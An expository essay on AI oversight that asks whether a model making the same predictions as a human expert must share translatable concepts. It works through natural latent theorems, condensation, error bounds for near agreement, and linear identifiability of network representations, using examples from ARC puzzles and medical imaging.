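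Comparing answers without their probabilities can hide both agreement and disagreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Two predictors that assign 49% and 51% to the same outcome give opposite answers, though they hardly differ. Two that assign 99% and 51% give the same answer, though one is nearly certain and the other is almost guessing. The paper's measure uses probabilities, but it was designed to study shared mistakes. It starts from the chance that two answers would match if each were drawn at random according to its predictor's probabilities. That chance is 50% for the first pair and 51% for the second, so it wouldn't help an overseer tell the pairs apart. Premise 1 calls for comparing the probabilities directly, for instance by KL divergence or logit distance.

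People supply probabilities in forecasting tournaments. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and language-model errors were strongly correlated on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions. This correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because when something happens that nearly all forecasters thought unlikely, they all have large errors, whether or not their probabilities were close.

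### The same answer from different rules

All of these measures compare outputs. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also compared the rules that people and models gave for their answers. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

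The researchers tested three AI models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model produced a grid and a written rule. In the main comparison, the models received the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. The human data came from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as pictures. The team sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. Four people independently classified a subset of the rules, with an average kappa of 0.70.

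With a medium reasoning budget and access to Python, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. Gemini's share was also about 27%, and Claude's was about 19%. The human figure is somewhat too low because, for 19% of the correct grids, people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those grids raises it to about 9%.

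An appendix gives the counts behind a further analysis of the rules' wording:

| | Intended | Correct but unintended | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,212 | 122 | 122 |
| Three models together | 686 | 158 | 70 |

Unintended rules make up 5% of the humans' rules and 17% of the models'. These figures cover only classifiable rules that came with correct grids, and the models' figure covers only the text setting. Because the figures count rules rather than puzzles, and many people solved the same puzzle, they don't show how often a person and a model solved the same puzzle by different rules, which an overseer would most want to know.

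In some puzzles, Claude's rule differs from the human one but gives the same answer. For one puzzle, a person wrote that the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours, sort them by number and take the second smallest, and it produced the correct grid. In another puzzle, the intended concept was the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, but Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule also works on the puzzle's other test grids, so a domain made up of those grids would show perfect agreement. It would fail on a similar puzzle where the bottom shape was denser than another shape in the stack.

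People might also have used number tricks if they had seen numbers, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They ran a preliminary check on a newer model, GPT-5.2, using puzzles from the related ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Replacing the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" changes nothing about the puzzles, but accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another, so the model was relying on the digits to some extent.

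A model's written rule doesn't directly show how the model reached its answer. Reassuringly, the rules matched the models' own grids in over 90% of cases. But when the researchers ran 48 test cases three times each, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of them, so a model may not have a single rule for a given puzzle.

A model can also find the intended rule and still give the wrong answer. When o3 saw the puzzles as pictures instead of text, it gave the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the right grid for only 29%, often because it misread the grid's size or colours. An overseer who looked only at answers would have underestimated how often the model had the human concept. Failing premise 1 therefore doesn't prove that the concepts differ.

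People's answers don't identify their rules either. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for rules that could explain wrong answers to similar puzzles. They started with a short program that solves a puzzle correctly, had a language model propose small edits, and kept the edited programs that reproduced a particular wrong answer. This worked for about half of the human mistakes they considered, and typically two different programs reproduced the same wrong grid. People and models also went wrong in similar ways, for example by adopting rules that were too simple or that explained only some of the examples. In 1.7% of the human mistakes that the method could reproduce, the reconstructed rule fitted every example the person had seen and differed from the intended rule only on the new grid.

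## When identical predictions guarantee translatable concepts

Different rules can give the same answer, so agreement on predictions doesn't establish premise 2 by itself. The strongest support for premise 2 comes from Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, which give additional conditions under which one person's concept must be computable from the concepts of anyone who makes the same predictions, however strange their model is.

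### Two orders of one deck

Suppose someone has removed a few cards from a deck, and nobody else knows which. Alice and Bob will see the order of the remaining cards. A dealer will then shuffle the deck thoroughly, and they will see the order again. The first order is the observable $X_1$ and the second is $X_2$. Alice thinks about the deck in terms of which cards it contains, and this is her latent, $\Lambda^A$. It has two useful properties:

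- *Mediation.* The two observables are independent once the latent's value is known. If Alice knows which cards are in the deck, the order before the shuffle tells her nothing more about the order after it.
- *Redundancy.* The latent's value can be worked out from either observable alone. Both orders show every card in the deck, so there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

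A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. (The deck is a simple case of one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a process that scrambles most of a system but leaves one part of it unchanged.)

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob divide what they see into the same two observables and assign exactly the same probability to every combination of outcomes. They also assume that each agent's latent mediates between the observables, meaning that the observables are independent given the latent. This independence has to hold only in the agent's own model, not in the world.

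Bob's latent can otherwise be anything. It might be the complete order of the cards before the shuffle, or a list of the missing cards in a private code, mixed with unrelated information such as last week's football results.

The result is also local, which is why an overseer can apply it to a domain D. $X_1$ and $X_2$ need not be everything the two agents can observe, so Alice and Bob may disagree about every other observable, including who took the cards and whether it will rain tomorrow.

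### Why Bob's latent must fix Alice's

The first theorem is called "mediator determines redund", where a redund is a latent that satisfies redundancy. If one latent mediates between two observables, and another latent can be worked out from either observable alone, then the value of the first latent fixes the value of the second.

To prove this, we can treat Alice's concept as a pair of readings, $f_1(X_1)$ from the first observable and $f_2(X_2)$ from the second. In Alice's model the two readings always match. Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observables, so the readings always match in Bob's model too. (This is the only step that uses predictive agreement.)

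Given any value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two readings are too. Two independent quantities can only be certain to match if neither varies. If the first order could still show the ace of spades as either present or missing, so could the second, and the two readings would sometimes disagree. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

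Wentworth and Lorell had earlier described the mediator as a pipe between the two observables. Anything we can learn from each end separately must have passed through the pipe.

The proof requires redundancy only for Alice's latent and mediation only for Bob's. This suits premise 2, which requires translation in only one direction. If Alice is the doctor and Bob is the model, the overseer has to check that the doctor's concept can be worked out from either observable, which doesn't require inspecting the model's internals. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so translation works in both directions.

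The theorem also needs at least two observables. With only one, every latent mediates trivially, because there is no other observable for it to be independent of. Bob could then use a latent that always equals zero, which gives no information about any other latent.

### Why nothing weaker gives a guarantee

By the second theorem, Alice can be certain that her mediating latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

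The "if" half follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob may use one of the observables as a latent. Once Bob knows $X_1$, $X_2$ can't tell him anything more about it, so $X_1$ counts as a mediator. By the same reasoning, so does $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of every possible mediator, it must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

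Without redundancy, identical predictions don't guarantee translatable concepts. For example, Alice and Bob might each model two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Alice's latent is the bias, which mediates between the flips, and Bob's is the result of the first flip. They can agree on the probability of every outcome, but Alice's latent can't be worked out from Bob's because one flip isn't enough to determine the bias.

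We have to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because translatability doesn't imply mediation. For example, a latent that always equals 7 is a function of anything Bob might use, but it explains nothing about the deck or the coin, and the theorem would be false if it allowed Alice to use such a latent. Without this assumption, a translation is guaranteed exactly when Alice's latent is redundant.

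A concept that fails the conditions may still be translatable into a particular model. Bob, for example, might also think in terms of the coin's bias. But the overseer can't infer this from Bob's matching predictions, and has to find evidence in Bob's model.

The same step in the proof also shows that a translation can consist only of processing the raw data. If Bob's latent is the first order of the cards, the translation is $f_1$, the rule that Alice would apply to the raw data herself. Bob's model contains the information only in unprocessed form.

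### Coins and gases

Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. Let $\epsilon_{red}$ be the number of bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent that may remain after seeing one of the observables. Let $\epsilon_{med}$ be the number of bits that the observables still share once Bob's latent is known. Then the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most

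$$\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}.$$

The proof attaches one copy of Alice's latent to each observable. Each attachment adds a redundancy error, and the two copies are then connected only through Bob's latent.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. Before the first flip, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The latent to be translated is the median of the first batch, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. The mediator is the coin's bias. The batches are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{med}$ is zero.

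The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch nearly determines the first batch's median too, because the two medians will be the same unless the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about ±0.03, so only about 6% of possible biases are close enough to one half to leave much doubt. In those cases the doubt is about one bit, so the average should be near 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. The theorem's bound is twice this, or about 0.12 bits. Only the second batch contributes any error, so a more careful count lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

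For a yes-or-no latent, the chance that the best guess is wrong is at most half the number of bits. A bound of 0.12 bits therefore means that someone who knew only the bias would name the wrong median at most 6% of the time. (The true figure is about 1.3%.)

Whether 0.12 bits is small depends on how uncertain the latent was to begin with. The median starts at one bit, so nearly all of its uncertainty is gone. But a disease that affects 1.6% of patients has only about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, so the same bound would allow a model whose latent carried no information about the disease. An overseer who cares about rare conditions needs much smaller errors.

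Carol's median illustrates the first theorem, but it isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. If we round the bias to the nearest tenth instead, we capture more of this information, but the two batches will give different answers more often because there are more boundaries for the bias to fall near.

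The total number of heads in both batches fails for a different reason. Anyone who knows the total and has seen the first batch can work out how many heads are in the second, so the batches aren't independent given the total. Wentworth and Lorell warn that most mistakes in using natural latents involve details like this. The bias and the average result sound like the same concept, but the average's extra digits reveal information about individual flips.

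Temperature is a better example. Take a gas that has settled down in a sealed container, and pick two small regions that are well apart, each with a huge number of molecules. Either region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region tells us almost nothing about the other. (In an earlier version of the example, where the pressure could also vary, the natural latent was temperature and pressure together.)

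Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature and instead tracks the path of every molecule between the two regions. That record also mediates between the regions, so the temperature must be computable from it. This result is more informative than the one in the card example, because Bob's latent is neither of the observables and looks nothing like Alice's.

### Human concepts and single readings

Some everyday concepts have high redundancy. We can tell a bicycle's colour from almost any patch of its frame in a photograph, and a laboratory can read a cat's genome from almost any of its cells.

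Medical concepts often meet the theorem's condition less well. A radiologist who gives an 80% probability of a collapsed lung from a film still has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The physician in Damar and Yaman's study missed about half of the collapsed lungs that CT confirmed. The film and the scan don't both settle the question for that physician, so the theorem gives no guarantee about "collapsed lung" for this pair of observables.

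The diamond in the vault is a harder case still. If someone can fool a sensor such as the camera, its reading doesn't determine where the diamond is, so redundancy fails in the situations ARC was worried about. Redundancy can hold if D includes only situations in which nobody has tampered with the camera, but then the overseer has to know that nobody has.

General ability in psychology is a well-studied example of a latent that mediates without being redundant. Psychologists often use it to explain the correlations between test scores, and assume that the scores are independent once it is known. But neither a single score nor a finite set of imperfect tests determines the ability. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) examines this problem, which persists even when the model's other ambiguities have been resolved. If the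 best prediction of the ability from all the scores correlates with it at 0.8, two equally valid versions of the ability can correlate with each other at only 0.28, so two psychologists could agree about every test score and still rank the same people quite differently on ability.

One remedy is to pool observables into larger groups. No natural latent exists for two single flips of a coin, even approximately, but a concept such as "mostly heads" becomes redundant when each observable is a batch of 1,000 flips. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend pooling rolls of a die. Treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500 is better than treating each roll as a separate observable, because the error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

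A hospital could put the X-ray, the breath sounds and the patient's history in one group, and the CT scan and the needle test in the other. Someone's friendships might be clear from any five years of their life, but not from any single afternoon.

Pooling makes premise 1 harder to satisfy, because the doctor and the model have to agree on the joint probabilities of everything in both groups. It also requires plenty of evidence, because if an event left only one trace, there is nothing to put in the second group.

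Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that people who want to be understood can look for parts of the world that have natural latents and choose words that refer to those. An overseer who can choose the concepts for a safety check could likewise prefer a concept that each of two independent sources of evidence is enough to determine.

Other researchers try to do without redundancy. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that hidden concepts can be recovered by comparing classes of data, if the classes are diverse enough. When that condition fails overall, local comparisons can still provide guarantees for some of the concepts, so this is another case where a partial claim holds without the global one. An overseer would still need suitably varied classes to compare.

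### A translation nobody has written down

The theorems show that a translation exists, but they don't give the overseer the translation itself. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

A network might take an X-ray as input and output probabilities for the result of a CT scan. Information from the X-ray reaches the output only through each layer in turn, so in the network's own model every layer mediates between the X-ray and the scan. If a doctor and the network make identical predictions, and the X-ray and the scan each settle whether the lung has collapsed, the theorem guarantees that the doctor's concept of a collapsed lung is a function of the numbers at each layer.

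However, one function that works runs the rest of the network and reads off the predicted CT result. The overseer could already see that result, so this translation gives them no new information. A probe is useful when it can read the concept more simply or earlier than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any simple probe exists.

A reviewer of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier presentation of the theory raised a similar concern. A model with plenty of computing power might drop the concept "tree" and store a complete classification of tree types instead. The model would still contain the information about what is a tree, and the theorems would still hold, but that information might not be stored anywhere easy to reach. The reviewer thought this was tolerable for communication but worse for interpreting a network. The reviewer also noted that the two learners need nearly the same observables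 and the same beliefs about them, that the theory doesn't explain how to pick the observables out of a general stream of data, and that Wentworth and Lorell seemed to have had difficulty building useful applications.

A reader of the 2025 paper asked how the theory could lead to uses in AI safety. The authors replied that anyone trying to apply it directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused" about abstractions, language and agency. They planned to work out the core of a theory of agency first and apply it afterwards.

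An overseer therefore shouldn't present the theorem as a guarantee about a language model already in use. Its conditions can still help the overseer decide which concepts are worth testing. If neither of two bodies of evidence settles whether a concept applies, even for the doctor, matching predictions are a weak reason to expect the model to have that concept.

### Noisy latents and a withdrawn proof

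The theory originally used a weaker kind of redundancy. It requires only that once we have seen one observable, we learn nothing more about the latent from the other, so the latent may stay uncertain. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave an example. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know what the temperature is.

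Latents of this kind are called stochastic, and here we can call them noisy. They are easier to find in data, but they give a less satisfying guarantee. A noisy latent can include irrelevant information, such as the roll of a die in another room, and nobody can compute that from Bob's latent. The researchers therefore wanted to show that wherever there is a noisy natural latent, there is also a deterministic one, whose value the observables nearly fix. In the bathroom, it would be whether the room is in the range of temperatures at which the mirror fogs. (As another reader pointed out, this only works if goose pimples appear over about the same range.)

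In August 2025, the post announced a proof meant to show that the deterministic latent's errors would be at most about nine times the noisy one's. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that one step was invalid, and the authors withdrew the proof after failing to repair it. The two theorems about Alice and Bob still hold, because they use the stricter definition of redundancy and don't rely on that step. But without the proof, finding a noisy latent isn't enough to show that the theorems apply.

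A year later, in August 2026, David Lorell published a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked line by line by a computer. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many outcomes, some deterministic latent has total error at most $C$ times that of the best noisy latent. The first proven value of $C$ was 1,771, and other contributors soon lowered it to 96.

With $C = 96$, an overseer who wants the deterministic latent's errors to total at most 0.1 bits needs a noisy latent whose errors total about 0.001 bits. If $C$ were 2, 0.05 bits would be enough. Known examples show that $C$ can't be below about 1.95, and numerical experiments suggest that the true value is close to 2, but nobody has proved a bound that tight.

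### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all of the observables. Most human knowledge is more layered, with some concepts that apply widely and others that matter only for a few questions. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is an attempt to account for these layers.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. The clerks must fetch every notebook with a tag that matches a visitor's questions, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

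If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, explaining the equations in both notebooks is wasteful, since a visitor may ask about both subjects. It is better to explain them in a third notebook with both sets of tags. An ordinary compression program would shrink the whole library, but a clerk might then have to unpack all of it to answer one question. The effort of retrieval gives the librarian a reason to divide the material into meaningful parts.

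In the version with probabilities, notebooks become latents and the amount of text becomes entropy. The amount read to answer a set of questions can never be lower than the entropy of the answers, and a condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same questions correspond, though not quite notebook by notebook. If we bundle a notebook with all the more widely shared notebooks above it, each librarian's bundle can be computed from the other's. A natural latent is the simple case with one notebook for all the questions and a separate notebook of leftover details for each question.

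In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski describes the two theories as making the same kind of argument. If agents agree on a few objective things, such as scientific instrument readings, then under further assumptions they will also share some abstract concepts. For an overseer, condensation has the advantage of starting from a list of questions, which is needed anyway to specify a domain.

Perfect condensation still has the problem with single readings, because it requires every latent to be recoverable from any one of the variables it helps to explain. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), a survey of open problems in the theory, describes a relaxed version called almost perfect condensation. This version only requires each latent to be recoverable from any large enough group of those variables.

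The survey's example uses a collection of biased dice, where each observation might be the sum of one roll from each of two dice. You can infer little about either die from a single sum, but you can infer the biases from enough sums. If two people both have almost perfect condensations of the same data, each of one person's latents is determined by a small set of the other's. The latents pair off one to one only if they are well separated, meaning that no two contribute to nearly the same observations.

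According to the survey, more realistic examples are still needed, and ordinary visual scenes are unlikely to qualify. Suppose one latent describes the rough shape of a tree and another describes a branch. The separation condition requires that we can work out the tree's shape without seeing the area around the branch, but we would need to see that area to be sure of the shape. The condition is easy to meet when the tree is vastly larger than the branch, but it fails when they are closer in size.

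In cases like this, the hope in the survey is that each concept in one model will correspond to a few in the other. A doctor's single concept might then be spread over several of the model's latents, and a probe for a single counterpart would miss part of it.

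## What follows when predictions are only nearly identical

The theorems about Alice and Bob assume that both agents assign exactly the same probability to every combination of outcomes, which no doctor and model will do. The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but an overseer also needs them to tolerate small differences between the two agents' predictions.

A reader commented on Wentworth and Lorell's paper that if near agreement in predictions were enough, even a superintelligence's concepts would have to map approximately onto ours in any part of the world it doesn't predict much better than we do. Wentworth and Lorell accepted this reasoning, but said that the theorems aren't always robust when agreement is only approximate. They added that an algorithmic version of the theory is robust, and that there are probably other ways around the problem.

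Another reader suggested a use for the theorems. A human and an AI could start with the same predictions, the AI could gather evidence, and the human could then read a concept off the AI's latent without seeing that evidence. This works if their initial predictions agree exactly, because a latent that is certain to fix the human concept will still fix it after any evidence. The authors expected near agreement to cause problems, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose the probabilities that the human and the AI assign to any event differ by at most 0.01. If they then see evidence that the human thought 5% likely, their updated probabilities can differ by up to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If the human thought the evidence only 1% likely, they can disagree completely. A doctor and a model that nearly agree about patients in general may therefore still disagree about a patient with an unusual film.

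### Comparing programs instead of probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* presents the algorithmic version. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealized reasoner that predicts data by looking for short computer programs that reproduce it. In the story, one inductor is a customer in a foreign bar who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the other is the bartender, who brings what the customer expected. Their success is puzzling because one example doesn't determine a category. If the bartender sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer sorted them by colour, the customer could point at a blue drink and get a pink one of the same strength.

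In the formal version, each drink is a string of binary digits, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and both inductors write their descriptions for the same computer $T$. A description has a shared part $\Lambda$, which applies to every drink, and a separate part $\phi_i$ with the details of drink $i$. Running the computer on both parts reproduces the drink, so $T(\Lambda, \phi_i) = x_i$. Mediation and redundancy then become conditions on length:

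- *Mediation.* The shared part and all the separate parts together are about as short as they can be while still reproducing every drink.
- *Redundancy.* For each single drink, the shared part and that drink's details are about as short as any description of that drink alone.

A shared part that satisfies mediation must include everything relevant to more than one drink, since otherwise the separate parts would repeat it. A shared part that satisfies redundancy can include only what is present in every drink, since anything else would waste text in some drink's description. By the theorem, a short program can compute the second kind of shared part from the first. If the customer's and the bartender's shared parts each satisfy both conditions, a short program can compute either one from the other.

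This is why the order succeeds. The bartender makes a new drink by combining the shared part with fresh random details. The customer can describe the new drink about as briefly as the old ones, so it doesn't surprise them. If the bar serves several kinds of drink, both inductors look for a way to divide the drinks into groups so that each group has its own shared part and different groups have no information in common. At most one such division exists, so if there is one, both will find it.

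This version doesn't require the two parties to assign equal probabilities, which is probably why the authors consider it robust. Someone who gives an outcome probability $p$ can record that outcome in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a slightly worse predictor needs a slightly longer description. The theorem already allows descriptions slightly longer than the shortest, and the extra length adds to the error in the translation.

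The conditions are still hard to meet. Both inductors need the same computer and background knowledge, and they have to observe the same strings, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". An overseer couldn't check the conditions, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description in general. The extra length also adds up over the data. A model that uses one extra bit per film will be 3,000 bits over the minimum after 3,000 films, and the theorem then allows about 3,000 bits of the doctor's concept to be missing from the model's latent, which could easily be the whole concept.

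### A bound for nearly identical predictions

We can also keep the probabilities and repair part of the original theorem. The derivation below is our own, but it uses only standard tools and is short enough to check.

Let $d$ be the *total variation* between the two sets of predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the doctor and the model assign to the same event. An event can involve both observables, such as "the film looks normal and the CT scan shows a collapse". The doctor's concept $C$ takes one of $k$ values, and the doctor can read it from either observable, so $C = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. The model's latent $\Lambda$ mediates exactly between the observables.

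1. According to the doctor, the two readings never conflict. The model's probability for any event is within $d$ of the doctor's, so the model gives a conflict a probability of at most $d$.
2. Once $\Lambda$ is known, the two readings are independent in the model. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest value of the first reading. The chance that the readings match is a weighted average of the first reading's probabilities, so it can't be more than $p$, and the chance of a conflict is at least $1-p$.
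3. Someone who knows $\Lambda$ and guesses that likeliest value will be wrong with probability $1-p$. Averaged over the values of $\Lambda$, this is at most $d$.
4. Fano's inequality, a standard result that converts error rates into bits, then gives

$$H(C \mid \Lambda) \le h(d) + d\log_2(k-1),$$

where $H(C \mid \Lambda)$ is the uncertainty about the concept that remains once the model's latent is known, and $h(d) = -d\log_2 d - (1-d)\log_2(1-d)$. (This form holds as long as $d$ is no larger than $1 - 1/k$. Because the readings can now conflict, $C$ has to mean one of them, and the bound works for either.)

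If $d$ is zero, the bound is also zero, and we recover the exact theorem. If $d = 0.01$, at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain for a yes-or-no concept, but up to about 10 bits can remain for a concept with $2^{1000}$ possible values.

The second figure reflects a loss that can actually occur, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose two screens each show a random code of 1,000 binary digits, and the human is certain that the codes are the same. The model assigns a 99% chance to this and a 1% chance that the screens are faulty and show unrelated codes. The model's latent is the shared code if the screens work and the word "faulty" if they don't. This latent mediates, and the two sets of predictions differ by no more than 0.01. But when the screens are faulty, the latent contains no information about the code on the first screen. It therefore lacks all 1,000 bits 1% of the time, an average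 loss of 10 bits.

A longer code would make the missing information as large as we like while $d$ stays at 0.01. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, so this is one way their guarantee can fail when predictions only nearly agree. The example looks much less serious if we count mistakes instead, because someone who knows the latent can still name the code 99% of the time.

Rare conditions need a much smaller tolerance, since a model that ignores a disease affecting 1% of patients can still be within 0.01 of the doctor's predictions.

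The error rate of at most $d$ is also calculated from the model's probabilities. If the doctor's probabilities are accurate instead, the guess could be wrong up to $2d$ of the time, because switching from the model's predictions to the doctor's can add another $d$.

We can relax the other assumptions in a similar way. If the doctor expects the two readings to conflict with probability $r$, then $d + r$ replaces $d$ in the bound. With $r = 0.05$ and $d = 0.01$, a yes-or-no concept could still have 0.33 bits of uncertainty. If the observables still share 0.001 bits of information given the model's latent, we add another 0.019 to $d$.

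Small differences between predictions can add up to a large total variation distance when there are many observations. Two forecasters who give a coin a 50% and a 51% chance of landing heads differ by 0.01 on a single flip, but by about 0.35 on the full record of 2,000 flips. Pooling observables into larger groups can therefore increase $d$.

Step 1 uses agreement about only one event, a conflict between the two readings. The overseer could therefore ask the model for the probability that the film and the CT scan point to different answers about the lung. If that probability is $q$, the bound is $h(q) + q\log_2(k-1)$, whatever else the two parties disagree about. The overseer would still need a model that predicts both observables jointly, and a reason to believe that its latent mediates between them.

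### Representations that match up to a linear map

Neither version shows what the translation looks like or whether a probe could find it, and the exact theorems don't either. A different theorem guarantees a simple translation for one family of networks.

A network in this family turns an input $x$ into a final representation $f(x)$, a vector of $m$ numbers. It also has a fixed vector $g(y)$ of the same length for each possible label $y$. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives the label's score, or *logit*, and the network converts the scores into probabilities:

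$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

The family includes many image classifiers, as well as language models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), with the tokens as labels. The function $f$ covers everything the network does before this last step, so two members of the family can have quite different architectures.

If two such models assign the same probability to every label for every input, then a single invertible matrix $A$ relates their representations, with $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for every input. This result is called *linear identifiability*. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a unified proof based on earlier work by several groups. Anyone who knows $A$ can convert a linear probe for one model into one for the other, so the result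 would help with premise 3 as well as premise 2.

The theorem requires *diversity*, meaning that the representations and the differences between label vectors must each vary in all $m$ dimensions. There must therefore be more labels than dimensions. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens as labels and representations on the order of a thousand numbers long.

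The proof is short. We pick a reference label $y_0$ and compare every other label with it. The sum in the denominator cancels, leaving

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

If the two models assign the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both, so the right-hand sides are equal too. We then choose $m$ labels whose difference vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent and make them the columns of a matrix $L$. The second model's difference vectors for the same labels form $L'$. This gives $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and since $L$ is invertible,

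$$f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x).$$

Each step concerns a single input, and the matrix depends only on the label vectors. If two models agree on films of adults, the linear relation holds for films of adults, regardless of what the models do with films of children. The theorem therefore applies to a domain D as it stands. (If D is narrow, the representations may not vary in all $m$ dimensions within it, and the matrix may not be invertible. But $f$ can still be computed from $f'$, and premise 2 needs translation in only one direction.)

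We can't restrict the labels in the same way. For each input, the models have to agree on the probabilities of at least $m+1$ labels. For a language model with 1,000 dimensions, that means 1,001 tokens. No more than 100 tokens can have a probability of 1% or higher, so at least 901 of the 1,001 must fall below 1%, and most will usually be far below it. Two models could therefore agree about every plausible next word and still not meet the theorem's conditions.

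We also learn little from the theorem about a tool that only answers yes or no. With two labels, diversity limits the representation to a single number, which already determines the output.

### Small KL divergence and unrelated representations

KL divergence is a natural way to measure near agreement, because the standard method of training these networks minimizes it. For one input, the divergence of model $q$ from model $p$ is

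$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)},$$

and researchers average this over the inputs. The formula weights each label's log ratio by the label's probability, so unlikely labels count for very little. Suppose two models predict a yes-or-no outcome, and one gives "yes" a chance of 1 in 1,000 while the other gives it 1 in a million. Their log probabilities for "yes" differ by 6.9, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The proof of linear identifiability depends on the log ratios.

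Nielsen and colleagues used this gap to construct a pair of models. In a two-dimensional illustration, the first model's representations of the inputs form clusters around a circle, one for each label, and each label vector points towards its cluster. The second model has the same clusters in a different order. Each label vector moves with its cluster, so every input keeps the same angle to its own label's vector.

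The next step is to lengthen all the label vectors in both models. As the vectors grow, both models assign the same label a probability approaching 1 for each input. They still rank the second and third labels differently, but the probabilities of those labels shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence. The inputs' representations don't change, so they remain as different between the two models as before.

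When the researchers increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, stayed between 0.0004 and 0.001.

A translation still exists in this construction, so Premise 2 holds. We can take a point in the first model, check which cluster it belongs to, and rotate it to that cluster's place in the second model. But two neighbouring points on either side of a boundary between clusters may end up far apart, so the translation isn't continuous, and no linear map can reproduce it.

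Premise 3 is weakened most when predictions are only nearly identical. Suppose the clusters for cars, trucks and ships are next to each other in the first model, so that a straight line separates vehicles from animals. If the second model has animal clusters between the vehicle clusters, a linear probe for "vehicle" may fail in that model, even though both models recognize trucks equally well.

This result is compatible with the bound on $H(C \mid \Lambda)$. By a standard inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0001 implies a total variation of at most about 0.007, which is small enough for the bound to be useful for a common yes-or-no concept. But the bound guarantees only that some function will recover the concept from the latent. The stronger claim that the relation is linear requires closer agreement.

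Ordinary training can also rearrange clusters. The researchers trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

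These two models perform equally well, but their predictions are not nearly identical. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so when a label was drawn from one model's predictions, the other typically gave it about a third as much probability. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

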